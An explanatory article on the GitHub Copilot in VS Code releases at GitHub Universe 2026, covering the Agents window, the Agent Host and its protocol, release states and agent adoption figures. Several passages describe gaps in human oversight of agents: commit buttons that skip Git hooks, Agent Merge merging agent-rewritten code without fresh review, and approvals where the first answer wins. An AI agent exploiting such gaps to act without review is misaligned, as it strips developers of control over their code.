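# GitHub Copilot in VS Code: the GitHub Universe 2026 releases

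## What was announced, and the terms needed to follow it

Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is a free code editor that Microsoft has published since 2015. Programmers use it to write, search, run and debug software on Windows, macOS and Linux, and extend it with add-ons from outside developers. Microsoft now releases a new stable version about once a week.

GitHub, which Microsoft has owned since 2018, is a site where programmers store code and work on it together. Its AI coding product, GitHub Copilot, began in 2021 as a tool inside the editor that suggested the next few lines of code. By 2026 it was also available as a terminal program called Copilot CLI, as a desktop app, on github.com, and in GitHub's phone app.

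GitHub Universe is GitHub's yearly developer conference. The 2026 conference took place in San Francisco and online on October 28 and 29, according to the invitation accompanying GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent for Linear is now generally available*. On the first day, Jay Parikh (2026) set out a vision of GitHub as a system for every stage of software delivery in *GitHub Universe 2026*. The VS Code announcements concern one part of that vision, in which a developer gives an AI agent a programming task, leaves it running, and checks the result later.

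### One failing test, step by step

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program on its own. It becomes an agent when other software, called a harness, lets it work on a task over many steps by making tool calls, which are structured requests such as "read this file" or "run this command". Microsoft's *Understand agent harnesses* defines the harness as the layer that connects the model to context and tools, coordinates the loop of requests and results, and tracks the work's progress.

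Suppose a small online shop has a function that calculates discounts. A test checks that 10 percent off $50 gives $45, and the test fails. The developer opens the Chat view in VS Code and types a request to fix the failure.

The harness first sends the model the request, any standing instructions for the project, the conversation so far, and a description of each available tool. The model, which may well run in a remote data center, replies with a tool call to run the tests. The harness checks the permission rules and either runs the command at once or asks the developer first. The test output shows a result of 40 instead of the expected 45, and the harness passes this back to the model. The model then makes a second tool call to read the file with the discount function, which subtracts 10 dollars instead of 10 percent. A third call edits the faulty line, and a fourth runs the tests again.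 They pass, so the model writes a short closing message and makes no further calls.

That exchange, from the developer's message to the agent's final reply, is one turn. It took four tool calls and five replies from the model, which never accessed a file directly. This is why the harness matters so much in the Universe announcements. It controls which tools the model can request, which requests need a person's approval, and which parts of the results the model receives.

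The harness also saves the messages, tool calls, results and code changes in a session. Microsoft's *Manage agent sessions in VS Code* describes a session as the workspace, code changes and conversations that belong to one task. The developer can reopen the session the next day and ask for a second test without explaining the shop again.

The Chat view in this example is a client, a program that displays a session and sends the developer's requests to it. Microsoft's *Agent Host architecture* also lists as clients the Agents window (a separate VS Code window for following many sessions) and its browser version. GitHub's phone app can also be a client. Several clients can show one session at once, provided that the session is not held inside any one of them. VS Code now has a background process, the Agent Host, that holds sessions so that clients can share them.

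Models and harnesses are easy to confuse, partly because some share a name. Anthropic makes a family of models called Claude and also a harness called Claude that VS Code offers. A developer who picks a Claude model inside the Copilot harness still gets Copilot's tools, commands and permission settings. Developers can pay for access to models from several companies through either a Copilot subscription or their own account with a model provider.

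Developers can also choose where the commands run. The agent in the example could have run the shop's tests on the developer's laptop, on another machine over the network, in a container with the project's tools, or on GitHub's cloud servers. The menu in VS Code makes this choice hard to distinguish from the choice of harness, because it lists harnesses and the cloud together. Selecting "Cloud" runs the Copilot harness on GitHub's servers. "Local" is the name of an older harness that Microsoft is retiring, and other harnesses can also work on local files.

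On the laptop, the agent can edit the developer's files directly or use a worktree, a second working copy of the same repository. A worktree keeps the agent's unfinished edits separate from the developer's files, but Microsoft warns that the agent can still run commands, use the network and reach files elsewhere on the disk.

### The two announcements and their dates

*GitHub Copilot in VS Code, Universe releases* (GitHub, 2026), the first of the two texts, is an unsigned post in GitHub's changelog, the running record of changes to its products. Most of its twelve short items describe what a feature does, and several give the command or setting that starts it. The introduction describes the theme as choice over which models to use, where agents run, and how the developer stays involved.

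GitHub had published such round-ups before, including GitHub (2026), *GitHub Copilot in VS Code, August 2026 releases*, which covered versions 1.132 through 1.135. Some features in the October Universe post predated the conference. The post refers to "the new Agent Host", but the August post already lists updates to it. The Copilot harness had become the default about a week before the conference, in version 1.143, which also introduced the comparison of models.

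Hailey Victory wrote the second text, Microsoft's *VS Code Wrapped* (2026), for the VS Code blog. It is a retrospective, meant to show how far the editor had come since Universe 2025 and what developers can do with it now. Victory sorts the year under seven headings:

- agents that keep working
- choosing an agent
- choosing a model
- managing parallel work
- shaping agents
- work beyond the chat
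- the editor itself

Victory's tone is more promotional than the changelog's. Victory writes that working with agents "has become the new normal" but gives no usage figure with this claim.

Both texts are the makers' own accounts, and they come from the same corporate group because Microsoft owns GitHub. They are good evidence that a feature exists and of how to turn it on, but poor evidence of how well it works. The same is true of Microsoft's release notes for version 1.144, which Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reprints.

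Gregor Suttie published an outside account a day later, *GitHub Copilot in VS Code at Universe 2026* (Suttie, 2026). Suttie is a blogger in Scotland who specializes in Microsoft's Azure cloud and holds the company's MVP award for community experts. Suttie checked the changelog against the release notes and the documentation, so the post is useful for checking release status, though Suttie acknowledges not having tried every feature.

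The changelog post, *VS Code Wrapped* and the 1.144 release notes are all dated October 28, 2026. There seems to have been no further post about Copilot in VS Code on October 30. The next version, 1.145, followed on November 4. By mid-November GitHub was also publishing a weekly series on all Copilot products. The date in a post's title can differ from its publication date. For example, GitHub (2026), *GitHub Copilot weekly releases — November 9*, which covered version 1.146, came out on November 16.

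### The twelve items and their release states

Microsoft labels unfinished features as experimental or preview. An experimental feature "might change or be removed", while a preview feature "might change before it becomes generally available", which is a somewhat stronger commitment. Neither label determines whether a feature is on by default. Model comparison, a preview feature, is on by default for eligible new sessions in the Agents window, while computer use is off until someone enables it.

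In the table, "general" means that the feature shipped in the stable editor and has no warning attached to it in these sources. It may not have been announced as generally available.

| Changelog item | What it does | Release state |
|---|---|---|
| Start and follow cloud sessions across Copilot clients | Runs a session on GitHub's servers, so that it continues with the laptop closed. The developer can pick it up in VS Code, the Copilot app, GitHub Mobile, github.com or Copilot CLI. | Disputed. No label in the changelog or the 1.144 notes; experimental in the 1.145 notes and the documentation. |
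| Keep agents working on your own machines | Keeps a session going after its project window closes, on the same computer or a remote one. | General |
| Move between the editor and Agents windows | Shows the same live Copilot session in both windows. | General |
| Control agents on your machine from your phone | Lets GitHub Mobile steer an agent that works on the developer's own computer. | Disputed. No label in the changelog; preview in the documentation, under the name "GitHub environments". |
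| Get a more consistent GitHub Copilot | Makes the Copilot harness the default for new sessions, for more uniform behavior across Copilot products. | General; the default since 1.143 |
| Install GitHub Copilot CLI with VS Code | Adds the terminal program through the Windows installer, during path setup on macOS, or on running `copilot` on Linux. | General, though the changelog's screenshot shows the installer for Insiders, the pre-release edition. |
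| Compare model results | Gives one task to several models or harnesses and shows the results side by side. A further model can recommend one of them. | Preview |
| Let your agent use your desktop apps | Lets Copilot read, click and type in other programs on macOS or Windows ("computer use"). | Disputed. Experimental in the 1.144 notes; public preview in GitHub's documentation, as Suttie found. |
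| Build your own client | Opens live sessions to other developers' programs through the Agent Host Protocol. | General; protocol version 1.0 |
| Discover marketplace customizations | Offers a page for finding skills, plugins and tool servers that extend an agent. | Preview |
| Strengthen existing plugin and marketplace controls | Extends the controls over plugins and the marketplaces that supply them. | Unclear. The Enterprise section of the 1.144 notes has no matching entry. |
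| Connect services with Copilot connectors | Gives agents context from services such as Slack, Notion and Microsoft Learn without a separate server setup for each. | Preview |

The disagreement over cloud sessions matters most because the changelog leads with them. In its opening example, a developer starts a cloud session from a phone at the morning meeting, steers it from VS Code at the desk, and checks on it from github.com at lunch. Microsoft's documentation says cloud sessions might change or disappear.

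Timing may explain part of the gap. The documentation pages are undated, and Microsoft has edited them since the conference. They now list the Local harness for removal in February 2027, while the 1.145 notes listed no upcoming deprecations. But cloud sessions were already labeled experimental in the 1.145 notes on November 4, one week after Universe. Microsoft either added the label within that week or left it out of the 1.144 notes. Either way, a team that planned around the October texts would have thought the feature was more settled than it was.

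For phone control, the changelog tells developers to run `code agent host --github-environment` in the project folder. Suttie could not find that option in the release notes or the Agent Host documentation, and advised readers to treat the exact command as GitHub's wording. The underlying feature is documented as a preview, with the same condition that the computer and its host process must stay on.

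The two companies' descriptions of computer use differ only in wording, and Microsoft's is more cautious. The difference matters little to an ordinary user, since the feature is off by default. It could matter to an organization whose rules allow preview features but forbid experimental ones.

The connectors and the marketplace are consistently labeled as preview features, and both are on by default. In companies on the Copilot Business or Enterprise plans, developers will see them only after an administrator allows preview features in the editor.

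The twelve items are also a selection. The 1.144 release notes describe several additions that have no heading of their own in the changelog post. They include image generation in chat and scheduled agent tasks that run in the cloud, both in preview, and a memory that carries facts about a repository from one session to the next. They also include Copilot Fusion, which chooses and combines models for the developer, and assisted permissions, in which a model judges how risky each tool call is and approves the low-risk ones. Microsoft's notes describe both Copilot Fusion and assisted permissions as "generally available", a term they do not use for any of the twelve.

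## How VS Code changed between October 2025 and October 2026

### What Universe 2025 announced

VS Code could already run agents when GitHub held Universe in October 2025. Copilot had an agent mode in the editor, another agent that ran on GitHub's servers, and a new terminal program. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered coding agents, and a developer who wanted to use several had to manage separate tools and subscriptions. *A Unified Experience for all Coding Agents* (2025), a VS Code blog post from early November, described this fragmentation as the problem the editor's team had set out to fix at the conference.

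GitHub highlighted four features in its announcement:

- The Agent Sessions view brought local and cloud sessions together in one list.
- Subagents let an agent hand a narrow task, such as a piece of research, to a helper with its own separate conversation. The main conversation stays shorter, which saves on the text the model has to process.
- Plan Mode had the agent study the code and write a step-by-step plan, and check that the plan covered the requirements, before it changed anything.
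- Subscribers to Copilot Pro+, one of the paid plans, could use OpenAI's Codex agent inside the editor.

All four went first to the pre-release Insiders edition, so most users of the stable editor did not have them on the day.

Victory wrote in Microsoft's *VS Code Wrapped* that working with agents in the editor was "still relatively new" in 2025. This slightly overstates the contrast between the two conferences, because VS Code already had agents in 2025. The VS Code team said at the time that "Agents took over VS Code in 2025." Over the following year, Microsoft mostly changed how many agents one person could run at once and how that person kept track of the results.

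### From monthly releases to a separate window

The first big update after the conference was version 1.109, in early February 2026. The VS Code team (2026) called it the biggest since Universe because developers could now run Claude and Codex agents beside Copilot. GitHub (2026) also listed parallel subagents and an indicator for sessions that need attention. Version 1.110 followed in early March and let developers fork a conversation, so they could return to an earlier point and try another approach without losing the first (GitHub, 2026).

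That was the last of the monthly releases. Microsoft then moved to weekly stable versions, and GitHub's (2026) round-up for March covered five of them, 1.111 through 1.115. The version number rose by four between Universe 2025 and early March, then by 34 between early March and Universe 2026. Features now arrive in small pieces, often labelled as previews first, and it is harder to say when any of them was finished.

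The Agents window grew out of Agent HQ, Microsoft's initial name for its work on managing many agents from one place. It reached the stable editor as a preview in May, with version 1.120. David Ramel tried it for Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with the New Agents Window in VS Code 1.120* and found it "extremely useful" to keep the window on a second screen while working in the editor. But the review panel showed an "Initialize Repository" button that did nothing for several minutes after he clicked it, and he could not find the button in Microsoft's documentation. He was using a slow computer and a folder of articles rather than a software project, so the trial gives only a rough idea of how the window behaved for programmers.

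Microsoft added features to the window through the summer. The May releases let developers open several sessions side by side and fetch the latest version of the code before an agent starts editing (GitHub, 2026). In June, developers could split one large change into several chats within a session, for example one for the code and another for the tests (GitHub, 2026). The July releases redesigned the layout, made the display of changes more compact, and extended worktrees to every harness. GitHub (2026) still described the window as a public preview on July 30. In August, Microsoft added a command, `/btw`, that opens a side conversation while the main one keeps running. GitHub said the side conversation shares the main chat's context.

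The current documentation no longer has the preview label. Microsoft evidently considers the window finished, although several features inside it are still experimental.

### How the Agents window works

The left side of the window lists sessions from all the developer's projects, the middle holds the conversation with the selected agent, and the right side has tabs for files, changes, search and a browser. The ordinary editor window stays open beside this one. Microsoft recommends the older window for working closely with one agent on code that the developer is also editing or debugging.

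To start a session, the developer picks a project folder, writes a request, and chooses where the agent will make its edits. VS Code's *Use the Agents window* lists two choices for a project that uses Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code. With "Branch", the agent works directly in the selected folder. With "New Worktree", it works in a worktree with its own branch, a line of changes that stays separate from the main version until someone merges it.

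Two agent sessions in the same folder can edit the same file, even though their conversations are separate. Microsoft therefore recommends a separate worktree for each parallel change to a project. It also recommends choosing parallel tasks that do not depend on each other. If one task needs the result of another, it should start only after the other is finished.

Version 1.143 added an experimental tool for finding and removing unused worktrees, which take up disk space. Since version 1.142, developers have been able to ask an agent to move its conversation, with the history intact, into a new worktree or another folder, according to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.142*. This is useful when a task begins as a question and turns into a fix.

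When several sessions are on screen, only one is active, and terminal commands run in that session's folder. A developer who loses track of which one is active can easily run a command on the wrong copy of the code. Microsoft advises checking which session is active before typing.

#### How the window groups changes

An agent may edit the same file many times, and the developer may edit it too. The Changes tab has four views of these edits. "Branch" shows everything that differs from the point where the branch began, and "Uncommitted" shows edits not yet saved to the project's history. "Session" shows the edits from one session, and "Last Turn" shows only those since the developer's latest message.

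Until October, a developer could discard changes only from the Uncommitted view. Version 1.143 extended this to the other three, and VS Code's *Visual Studio Code 1.143* explains that the same button has a different effect in each. Suppose that an agent edits a file, the developer then corrects a comment in it by hand, and the agent edits it again in a second turn:

| View in which the developer selects Discard | Agent's first edit | Developer's own edit | Agent's second edit |
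|---|---|---|---|
| Last Turn | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Session | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| Branch | Removed | Removed | Removed |

The Branch view needs care because it restores the file to its state before the branch began, removing the developer's own work too. It also deletes any file that the branch added.

At the time of Universe, the ordinary editor window still had worse tools than the new window for rejecting an agent's work. Users had told Microsoft that approving or rejecting agents' edits in the ordinary window was difficult with the Copilot harness. In response, version 1.143 added an experimental "Keep" button that marks a whole file as reviewed and removes it from the list until the agent changes it again. The matching "Undo" button, and both buttons for single changes within a file, were still only planned.

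#### Moving between the two windows

"Open in Editor" moves a session from the Agents window to the main editor, and "Open in Agents" moves it back. Both windows show the same live session on the Agent Host, so nothing needs to be copied. For example, a developer following five agents in the Agents window can open a stuck agent's conversation next to the debugger.

Sessions that use the old Local harness and Codex sessions started from OpenAI's add-on run only in the main window. The Agents window's menu doesn't include the plan agent, so a developer who wants the planning step from Universe 2025 has to type `/plan` or ask Copilot for a plan.

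### Three sessions in one morning

The online shop from the earlier example can show how the parts fit together. The developer has three jobs to hand out: making the discount function round its results properly, showing the discount in the confirmation email, and fixing the separate stock-tracking program, which sometimes reports a negative number.

The developer starts the first two in new worktrees of the shop's repository and the third in the stock program's folder. Each request describes the desired outcome and how to check it. Pressing Alt+Enter sends a request without opening its session, so all three are running within a few minutes.

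The stock session stops first because it needs approval to run a script on the test database. The sessions list shows that it needs input. The developer checks that the command only reads data, then approves it.

Next the discount session finishes. In the Session view the developer sees two changed files, the function and its test. The rounding looks wrong for half cents, so the developer selects those lines in the diff, which shows the old and new code, and leaves a comment. The agent makes a correction, and the Last Turn view now shows only that change, which takes a few seconds to read. The developer opens a terminal in the session's worktree, runs the tests, and commits the change.

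The email session has completed its task but has also reformatted an unrelated style sheet. The developer discards the changes to that file in the Session view and keeps the rest. The tests pass here too.

Then the developer combines the two branches and runs the tests again, and one fails. The discount agent had changed the function to return cents instead of dollars, so the email now shows a price of $4,500 for a $50 order. Each change was correct in its own worktree. This is why Microsoft tells developers to rerun the checks on the combined result and to keep the sessions available until those checks pass. The developer sends the failed test to the email session, which still has the whole conversation about that code, and gets a fix.

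By this time the stock agent has found a likely cause but has changed nothing. The developer still has to check its report. Microsoft says in the documentation, "A completed response isn't proof that the task is correct."

In this example, the agents worked at the same time, but the developer answered questions, read changes and ran checks one at a time. The window helped the developer find the next task faster.

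### Committing, merging and running on a schedule

The Agents window lets a developer skip the most in the last steps, committing changes and creating a pull request. Its Commit button records every current change in the session's repository and has a model write the description. Both this button and "Create PR" bypass two kinds of Git hooks, the small scripts many teams use to check a change before Git accepts it. A hook might refuse a commit that contains a password, for example. Microsoft discloses this and asks developers to run the required checks first, but developers now have to remember checks that used to run automatically.

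A pull request (PR) is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project. Other people can comment on it, and automated tests usually run on it. When a feature called Agent Merge is on, VS Code watches the pull request and has the agent deal with whatever blocks the merge. The developer chooses whether the agent handles reviewers' comments, failed tests, conflicts with other people's changes, or all of them.

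The developer also chooses whether a person or Agent Merge does the merging. "Off" leaves it to a person. "On" lets Agent Merge do it once the required checks and approvals are in place. A middle setting lets Agent Merge do it only if it has not changed the branch, so that nobody's approval covers code the agent wrote afterwards.

How safe "On" is depends on the project's rules. If a project requires only passing tests, an agent can rewrite the code and merge it without anyone reading it again, unless the project also requires a person to approve the latest version. Agent Merge is experimental and must be enabled in a setting. It also switches the session to assisted permissions and Autopilot, a mode in which the agent continues without stopping for the developer. Microsoft warns that the repairs use paid model requests.

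An automation is a saved task that an agent runs on demand or on a schedule, so a developer doesn't have to start each run. VS Code's *Create and manage agent automations* suggests using them to summarize recent changes or sort new bug reports. A local automation can use the developer's own tools and files. Cloud automations, still in preview, run on GitHub's servers even when the developer's computer is off. They can also start in response to an event, such as a new bug report or pull request. According to GitHub, anyone who can write to a repository can create a cloud automation there.

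A week after Universe, *Visual Studio Code 1.145* added cron schedules for local automations. Cron is a Unix notation for repeating times, and it allows patterns that the preset choices did not cover, such as "every weekday at 7:30".

### Changes to the editor itself

Microsoft spent far more of the year on agents than on the editor itself, though Victory's post has a section titled "Still your editor". Microsoft's recap of the road to Universe, reposted by a Windows forum member as *Visual Studio Code version 1.144 release available* (2026), has eleven points, nine of which concern agents, models or chat. The other two are a new Markdown editor and a refreshed look for the light and dark themes.

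Programmers write most documentation in Markdown, a plain-text format with symbols for headings, links and other elements. In the new editor, writers can edit the formatted page directly or switch to the source text. Version 1.142 added image pasting, renaming of linked files, and a navigation bar.

Work on the core editor picked up again after the conference. One of the main items in *Visual Studio Code 1.149*, released on December 2, is an experimental version of syntax highlighting, which colors code to make it easier to read. In Microsoft's own test, it cut the time to process a JavaScript file of about 200,000 lines from 9.0 seconds to 3.5.

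### How common agent work has become

Victory gave no usage figure for the "new normal", but GitHub published one the same day in *Octoverse* (2026), its yearly report on activity on the site. More than 40 percent of pull requests in September 2026 started with "an agent's first draft", up from 17 percent in March. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, and EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) both use the quoted phrase. News reports shortened the finding, as Constantin (2026) did in *GitHub Universe* with a headline about agents starting 40 percent of pull requests.

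The longer wording is more accurate. GitHub counted pull requests whose first draft came from an agent it could detect. A person may have rewritten much of the code afterwards, and the figure does not measure the share of all code that agents write. It is also a minimum, because some agents leave no trace. Rojas goes too far in calling this "the default way software gets written", since GitHub detected no agent in more than half of the pull requests.

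Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March. If the agents' share was between 40 and 50 percent, pull requests without a detected agent also grew, from an estimated 90 million or so in March to between 110 and 165 million in September. Perhaps people were writing more software by hand, or perhaps many agents went undetected. GitHub said that activity picked up around June as models, tools and cloud services improved, but did not credit any one of them.

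Two outside counts show a similar trend with lower numbers. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, which tracks public pull requests on GitHub, found signs of an agent in 32.5 percent of the pull requests it sampled through September 27. AI World (2026) looked at a million repositories of critical open-source software and found that agents co-authored 10 percent of pull requests in May, up from 2 percent the previous October. Projects that many others depend on seem to have adopted agents more slowly than GitHub as a whole.

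All three sources count pull requests rather than people. A developer with five sessions can produce five pull requests in a morning, and an automation can produce more overnight. The figures show that agent work is a large and fast-growing part of activity on GitHub, but not whether most developers use agents or a minority uses them heavily.

They are also weak evidence about VS Code. In Amplifying's latest weekly table, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has more than a hundred times as many pull requests as Copilot's agent. The table probably understates Copilot's use, because developers who use it in the editor and commit the result themselves may leave no trace of it. Still, much of the growth GitHub reported at its conference seems to come from other companies' agents. "The new normal" fairly describes activity on GitHub, but Microsoft has not shown that it describes the typical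 VS Code user.

### Whether people can review it all

The main objection to running many agents is that someone has to review their work. If three agents each finish a task in ten minutes and carefully reviewing each task takes twenty, a fourth agent only adds to the work waiting for review.

In GitHub's data, about 87 percent of the pull requests that agents started changed more than one file, compared with 79 percent of the others. Rojas takes this as a sign of more work for reviewers, which is plausible, but the gap is modest and the number of files is only a rough guide to reading time. The sixfold rise in volume is probably the greater burden. Open-source maintainers, often volunteers, feel it most because strangers can send them pull requests. GitHub raised this problem in early 2026, according to Briefly's *GitHub's Points to a More Global, AI-Challenged Open Source Ecosystem in 2026*,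 though that is an automated summary and so a weak source. AI World also noted that developers have more new code to review.

Other figures suggest that work has continued despite the queue. Developers merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to September 2026, up from 402 million two years earlier. AI World found that the share of contributions rejected had fallen in the projects it studied, and concluded that the agents' work was not necessarily of lower quality. But a project can also merge more and reject less when its reviewers read less carefully. Neither source measured how long reviews took or how many faults reviewers missed. EconoTimes similarly notes that GitHub's totals count activity and do not assess software quality.

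At Universe, Parikh said, "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters." In practice, Microsoft has responded by making review quicker. With the Last Turn view, a developer doesn't have to reread a whole change after a small correction. In November, *Visual Studio Code 1.146* added an experimental Inbox mode, off by default, which lists the sessions that need a person first and lets the developer snooze those that can wait. Since version 1.145, a developer can also have one company's agent check another's work within a single session, for example by asking Claude to review a plan that Copilot wrote.

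Most of these features reduce the time a developer spends finding the next decision to make, which is significant when a dozen sessions are running. They do less to reduce the time needed to understand an unfamiliar change. A second agent might help with that if it catches mistakes the first one missed, but Microsoft has published no figures on how often this happens. Until it publishes some, a developer who wants to read every change before merging it should probably run fewer agents than the window allows.

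## The Agent Host and its protocol

The Agent Host communicates with the Agents window and the ordinary editor through a protocol that Microsoft has published for others to use. Until the summer of 2026, most sessions belonged to a single window, and developers noticed this mainly when they closed that window.

### When each window ran its own agent

Each VS Code window runs its add-ons in a helper process called the extension host, separate from the core of the editor. Copilot Chat was one of these add-ons, so its agent harness ran there too.

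This tied every agent to a window. *Introducing the Agent Host for persistent, portable agent sessions* (Lourens, Peet and Murtaugh, 2026) explains that closing the window stopped the harness, and that each open window loaded its own copy of the agent software. A slow add-on could also hold up the agent, because they shared a process. In late 2025 the VS Code team had let users close a chat while its agent kept working in the background, but closing the project's folder still ended the work.

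Suppose the developer of the online shop asks for a fix to the discount function and closes the folder while the tests are running. Under the old design, any edits the agent had already made would stay on disk, but its loop of model and tool calls would stop.

Suttie lost a session when a laptop restarted for an update while an agent was rewriting Azure configuration files. The files survived, but the conversation, the plan and three finished checks did not. Suttie points out that the new design would not have helped, because a local Agent Host stops when VS Code quits. It does help in the more common case where someone closes windows to tidy up.

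Microsoft also rebuilt this part of the editor because it wanted Copilot in VS Code to use the Copilot SDK, the software kit behind GitHub's other Copilot products. Using the SDK required changing how the editor ran the harness anyway.

### One process for all the sessions

A single Agent Host serves every VS Code window on the machine and can work with files and run commands without any window attached. According to Microsoft's *Architecture*, a May 2026 draft, the desktop version starts the host only when needed and restarts it up to five times if it crashes.

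The host can also run as a standalone server, on the same computer or a remote one. VS Code communicates with a local host through a message port, which links two processes on one machine, and with a remote host through WebSocket, a standard way to keep a two-way connection open over a network.

Each harness connects to the host through an adapter, which translates between the harness's events and the host's common format. The Copilot adapter uses the Copilot SDK, which starts the Copilot runtime as a child process. The Claude adapter loads Anthropic's software kit and translates its sessions, tools, permissions and subagents, while keeping features that only Claude has. Codex also has an adapter. According to Microsoft's *Design Decisions*, the software behind each adapter, rather than the host, calls the model and uses its own credentials.

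A request typed in the Agents window therefore goes to the host, then through an adapter to the harness, and then to the model. The answer returns along the same route.

The extension host still runs the add-ons, some of which supply tools to agents. If a database add-on offers a tool for querying tables, for example, the Agent Host sends each call for that tool to the editor window where the add-on is running. When the developer closes that window, the session continues, but the agent can no longer use the tool.

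The Local harness, which Microsoft is retiring, still runs in the extension host rather than the new process. So do sessions that developers started before the change and continue after it.

### How the protocol keeps several windows in step

A direct link was enough when one window ran one agent. The Agent Host can keep running after any window closes and may have to communicate with several versions of VS Code at once, so the team created a fixed message format, the Agent Host Protocol (AHP). Microsoft's drafts from May and June 2026 describe it in detail, but version 1.0 later brought breaking changes, and some of the names in the drafts may be out of date.

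**Messages.** AHP uses JSON-RPC, an existing convention for programs to call each other using structured text. A request has an identifier, and the response repeats it so that the client can match the two. A notification has no identifier and gets no response. According to Microsoft's *Specification Overview*, a client uses requests to create a session or read a file, and notifications to report the user's actions in a session, such as sending a message or approving a command.

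**Channels.** Everything a client can follow has a channel, addressed by a URI (the format web addresses use). `ahp-root://` is the channel for the whole host, including its list of agents and models. Microsoft's *Common Types* gives `ahp-session:/` and `ahp-chat:/`, each followed by an identifier, as the addresses of individual sessions and chats. Terminals and sets of file changes have channels too. A client subscribes only to what it displays, so a phone showing one conversation doesn't have to receive every terminal's output. Images and long tool outputs stay outside the shared state until a client fetches them.

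The host sends each new subscriber a snapshot of the current state, followed by actions, which are small descriptions of changes, such as "a turn started" or "this tool call needs approval". Microsoft's *Actions* defines an envelope around each action. The envelope identifies the channel and the client that produced the action, gives the reason if the host refused it, and includes a sequence number. Only the host assigns these numbers, so every client receives the same changes in the same order.

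**Reducers.** A reducer is a function that computes the next state from the current state and one action. If *s*₄₀ is the state after action 40 and *a*₄₁ is the next action, then *s*₄₁ = *f*(*s*₄₀, *a*₄₁). The host and the clients run the same function *f*, whose result depends only on those two inputs. Two clients that start from the same snapshot and apply the same actions therefore reach the same state. The reducer only updates the record of the session. A separate part of the host runs the command, so it runs once even when three clients are connected.

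**Optimistic updates.** Over a slow network, a button that waited for the host's reply would feel broken. Each client therefore applies the user's action to its own display at once and sends it to the host at the same time. To be able to correct itself later, the client keeps the last state that the host confirmed, plus a list of its own pending actions. The screen shows the confirmed state with the pending actions applied on top. Microsoft's *Write-Ahead Reconciliation* sets out what the client does with each action that arrives from the host:

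- If it is the client's own action coming back, the client moves it from the pending list to the confirmed state.
- If it came from elsewhere, the client adds it to the confirmed state and reapplies its pending actions on top.
- If the host rejected it, the client deletes it from the pending list, and its effect disappears from the screen.

This seldom causes trouble, because most actions add something new to a session instead of altering what is already there.

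**Reconnection.** When a client reconnects, it sends the host the last sequence number it received. If the host's buffer of recent actions goes back far enough, the host sends every action after that number. Otherwise it sends a fresh snapshot. In both cases the client discards its pending actions. An approval that reached the host before the connection dropped is included in what the host sends, but if it never arrived, the user has to approve again. This is slightly inconvenient, but it seems safer than a forgotten approval taking effect ten minutes later.

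### Two answers to one request

The agent working on the shop's stock program needs approval to run a script on the test database. The developer has the session open in an editor window, and a colleague has it open in a browser on the developer's second computer. At almost the same moment, the developer approves the script and the colleague denies it.

| Step | Host's number | What happens | Editor window shows | Browser shows |
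|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | The host sends the request for approval to both clients. | Waiting | Waiting |
| 2 | None yet | The developer approves. The editor updates its own display and sends the approval. | Running | Waiting |
| 3 | None yet | The colleague denies. The browser updates its own display and sends the denial. | Running | Cancelled |
| 4 | 42 | The approval reaches the host first. The host accepts it, starts the script and sends action 42 to both clients. | Running | Running |
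| 5 | 43 | The denial arrives. The host rejects it because the tool call no longer awaits approval. | Running | Running |
| 6 | 44 | The script finishes, and the host sends the result. | Completed | Completed |

The two screens differ from step 2 until step 4. When action 42 reaches the browser, its confirmed state changes from "waiting" to "running". The browser then reapplies its pending denial, which should have no effect because a denial applies only to a waiting call. At step 5, the browser deletes the denial and can show the colleague the host's reason. In both clients, the confirmed state has gone from waiting to running to completed.

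Microsoft's *AHP and the Agent Client Protocol* states that any client can answer a permission request and that the first answer wins. If the denial had reached the host first, the host would have cancelled the call and rejected the approval. A colleague who denies a dangerous command half a second after someone else approves it cannot stop it that way. Any client can still cancel the whole turn, but the script may have changed the database by then.

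The rule suits one person with several screens better than two people who disagree. So does the way sessions handle steering messages, which redirect an agent in the middle of a turn. According to Microsoft's *State Model*, a session holds only one steering message at a time, so if the developer and the colleague each send one before the agent has picked either up, the later message replaces the earlier one. Ordinary queued messages instead wait and start new turns in order of arrival.

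### What the protocol standardizes

AHP standardizes the client's view of a session: its turns, text, tool calls and their status, approvals, terminals and file changes. It does not cover how an agent reasons, what it puts in the model's context, how it defines and calls its tools, or how agents communicate with each other. Copilot and Claude can approach the same task quite differently and still produce sessions that any client can display.

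Microsoft calls it "a hard rule" that nothing specific to one agent reaches the clients. Each harness has its own names for the tools that run a command or search a file. Its adapter converts each call into a generic one, with one description to show while the tool is running and another for when it finishes. To support a new harness, a developer writes a new adapter without changing the clients.

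The drawback is that clients depend on the adapter's descriptions. A person who approves a tool call in a custom client may be reading a sentence that the adapter produced. In the May draft, the tool's actual input and the preview of its file edits are both optional fields, and if the adapter omits them, the person has much less to judge by.

The protocol is equally generic in how it represents file changes. VS Code's host tracks them with Git, but AHP refers only to "changesets", so another host could use a different system. Lourens and colleagues give the example of an in-memory file system, as in the browser version of VS Code.

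### How it compares with older protocols

Victory's retrospective compares AHP to the Language Server Protocol (LSP), which also came out of VS Code. Features such as code completion need software that can analyze code in each programming language. Without a shared protocol, supporting twenty languages in ten editors would take up to 200 separate integrations. LSP reduces this to 30 components, with one server for each language and one client for each editor.

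AHP could save work in a similar way, but its host holds the authoritative copy of the session, and editors can connect to it and disconnect. In LSP, the editor holds the authoritative copy of the open file, and the server analyzes it.

The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) is closer in purpose. Zed, the company behind the Zed code editor, launched it with Google in 2025 to connect one editor to one coding agent. ACP's *Introduction* argues that without the protocol, every new pairing of agent and editor needs custom work, and that developers who choose an agent often have to accept whatever interface comes with it.

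Microsoft presents the two protocols as complementary and describes AHP as "a mutex over ACP". A mutex is a lock that lets only one program at a time use a shared resource. Many clients would connect to a host through AHP, and the host would pass their requests to an agent one at a time through ACP. This design is possible, but VS Code does not use it for Copilot and Claude, whose adapters use the providers' own software kits.

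The division between the two protocols may not stay so neat. The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) documentation on remote connections allows a client to resume a session after a dropped connection, although Microsoft's comparison lists reconnection as something ACP does not specify. Developers must still handle detecting the failure and retrying. ACP's session setup rules also let each agent decide whether a session can be active on several connections at once. Neither provision gives several clients a shared, numbered history, as AHP does, but they might be enough for an editor maker that already supports ACP and only wants sessions to survive a lost connection.

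### From draft to version 1.0

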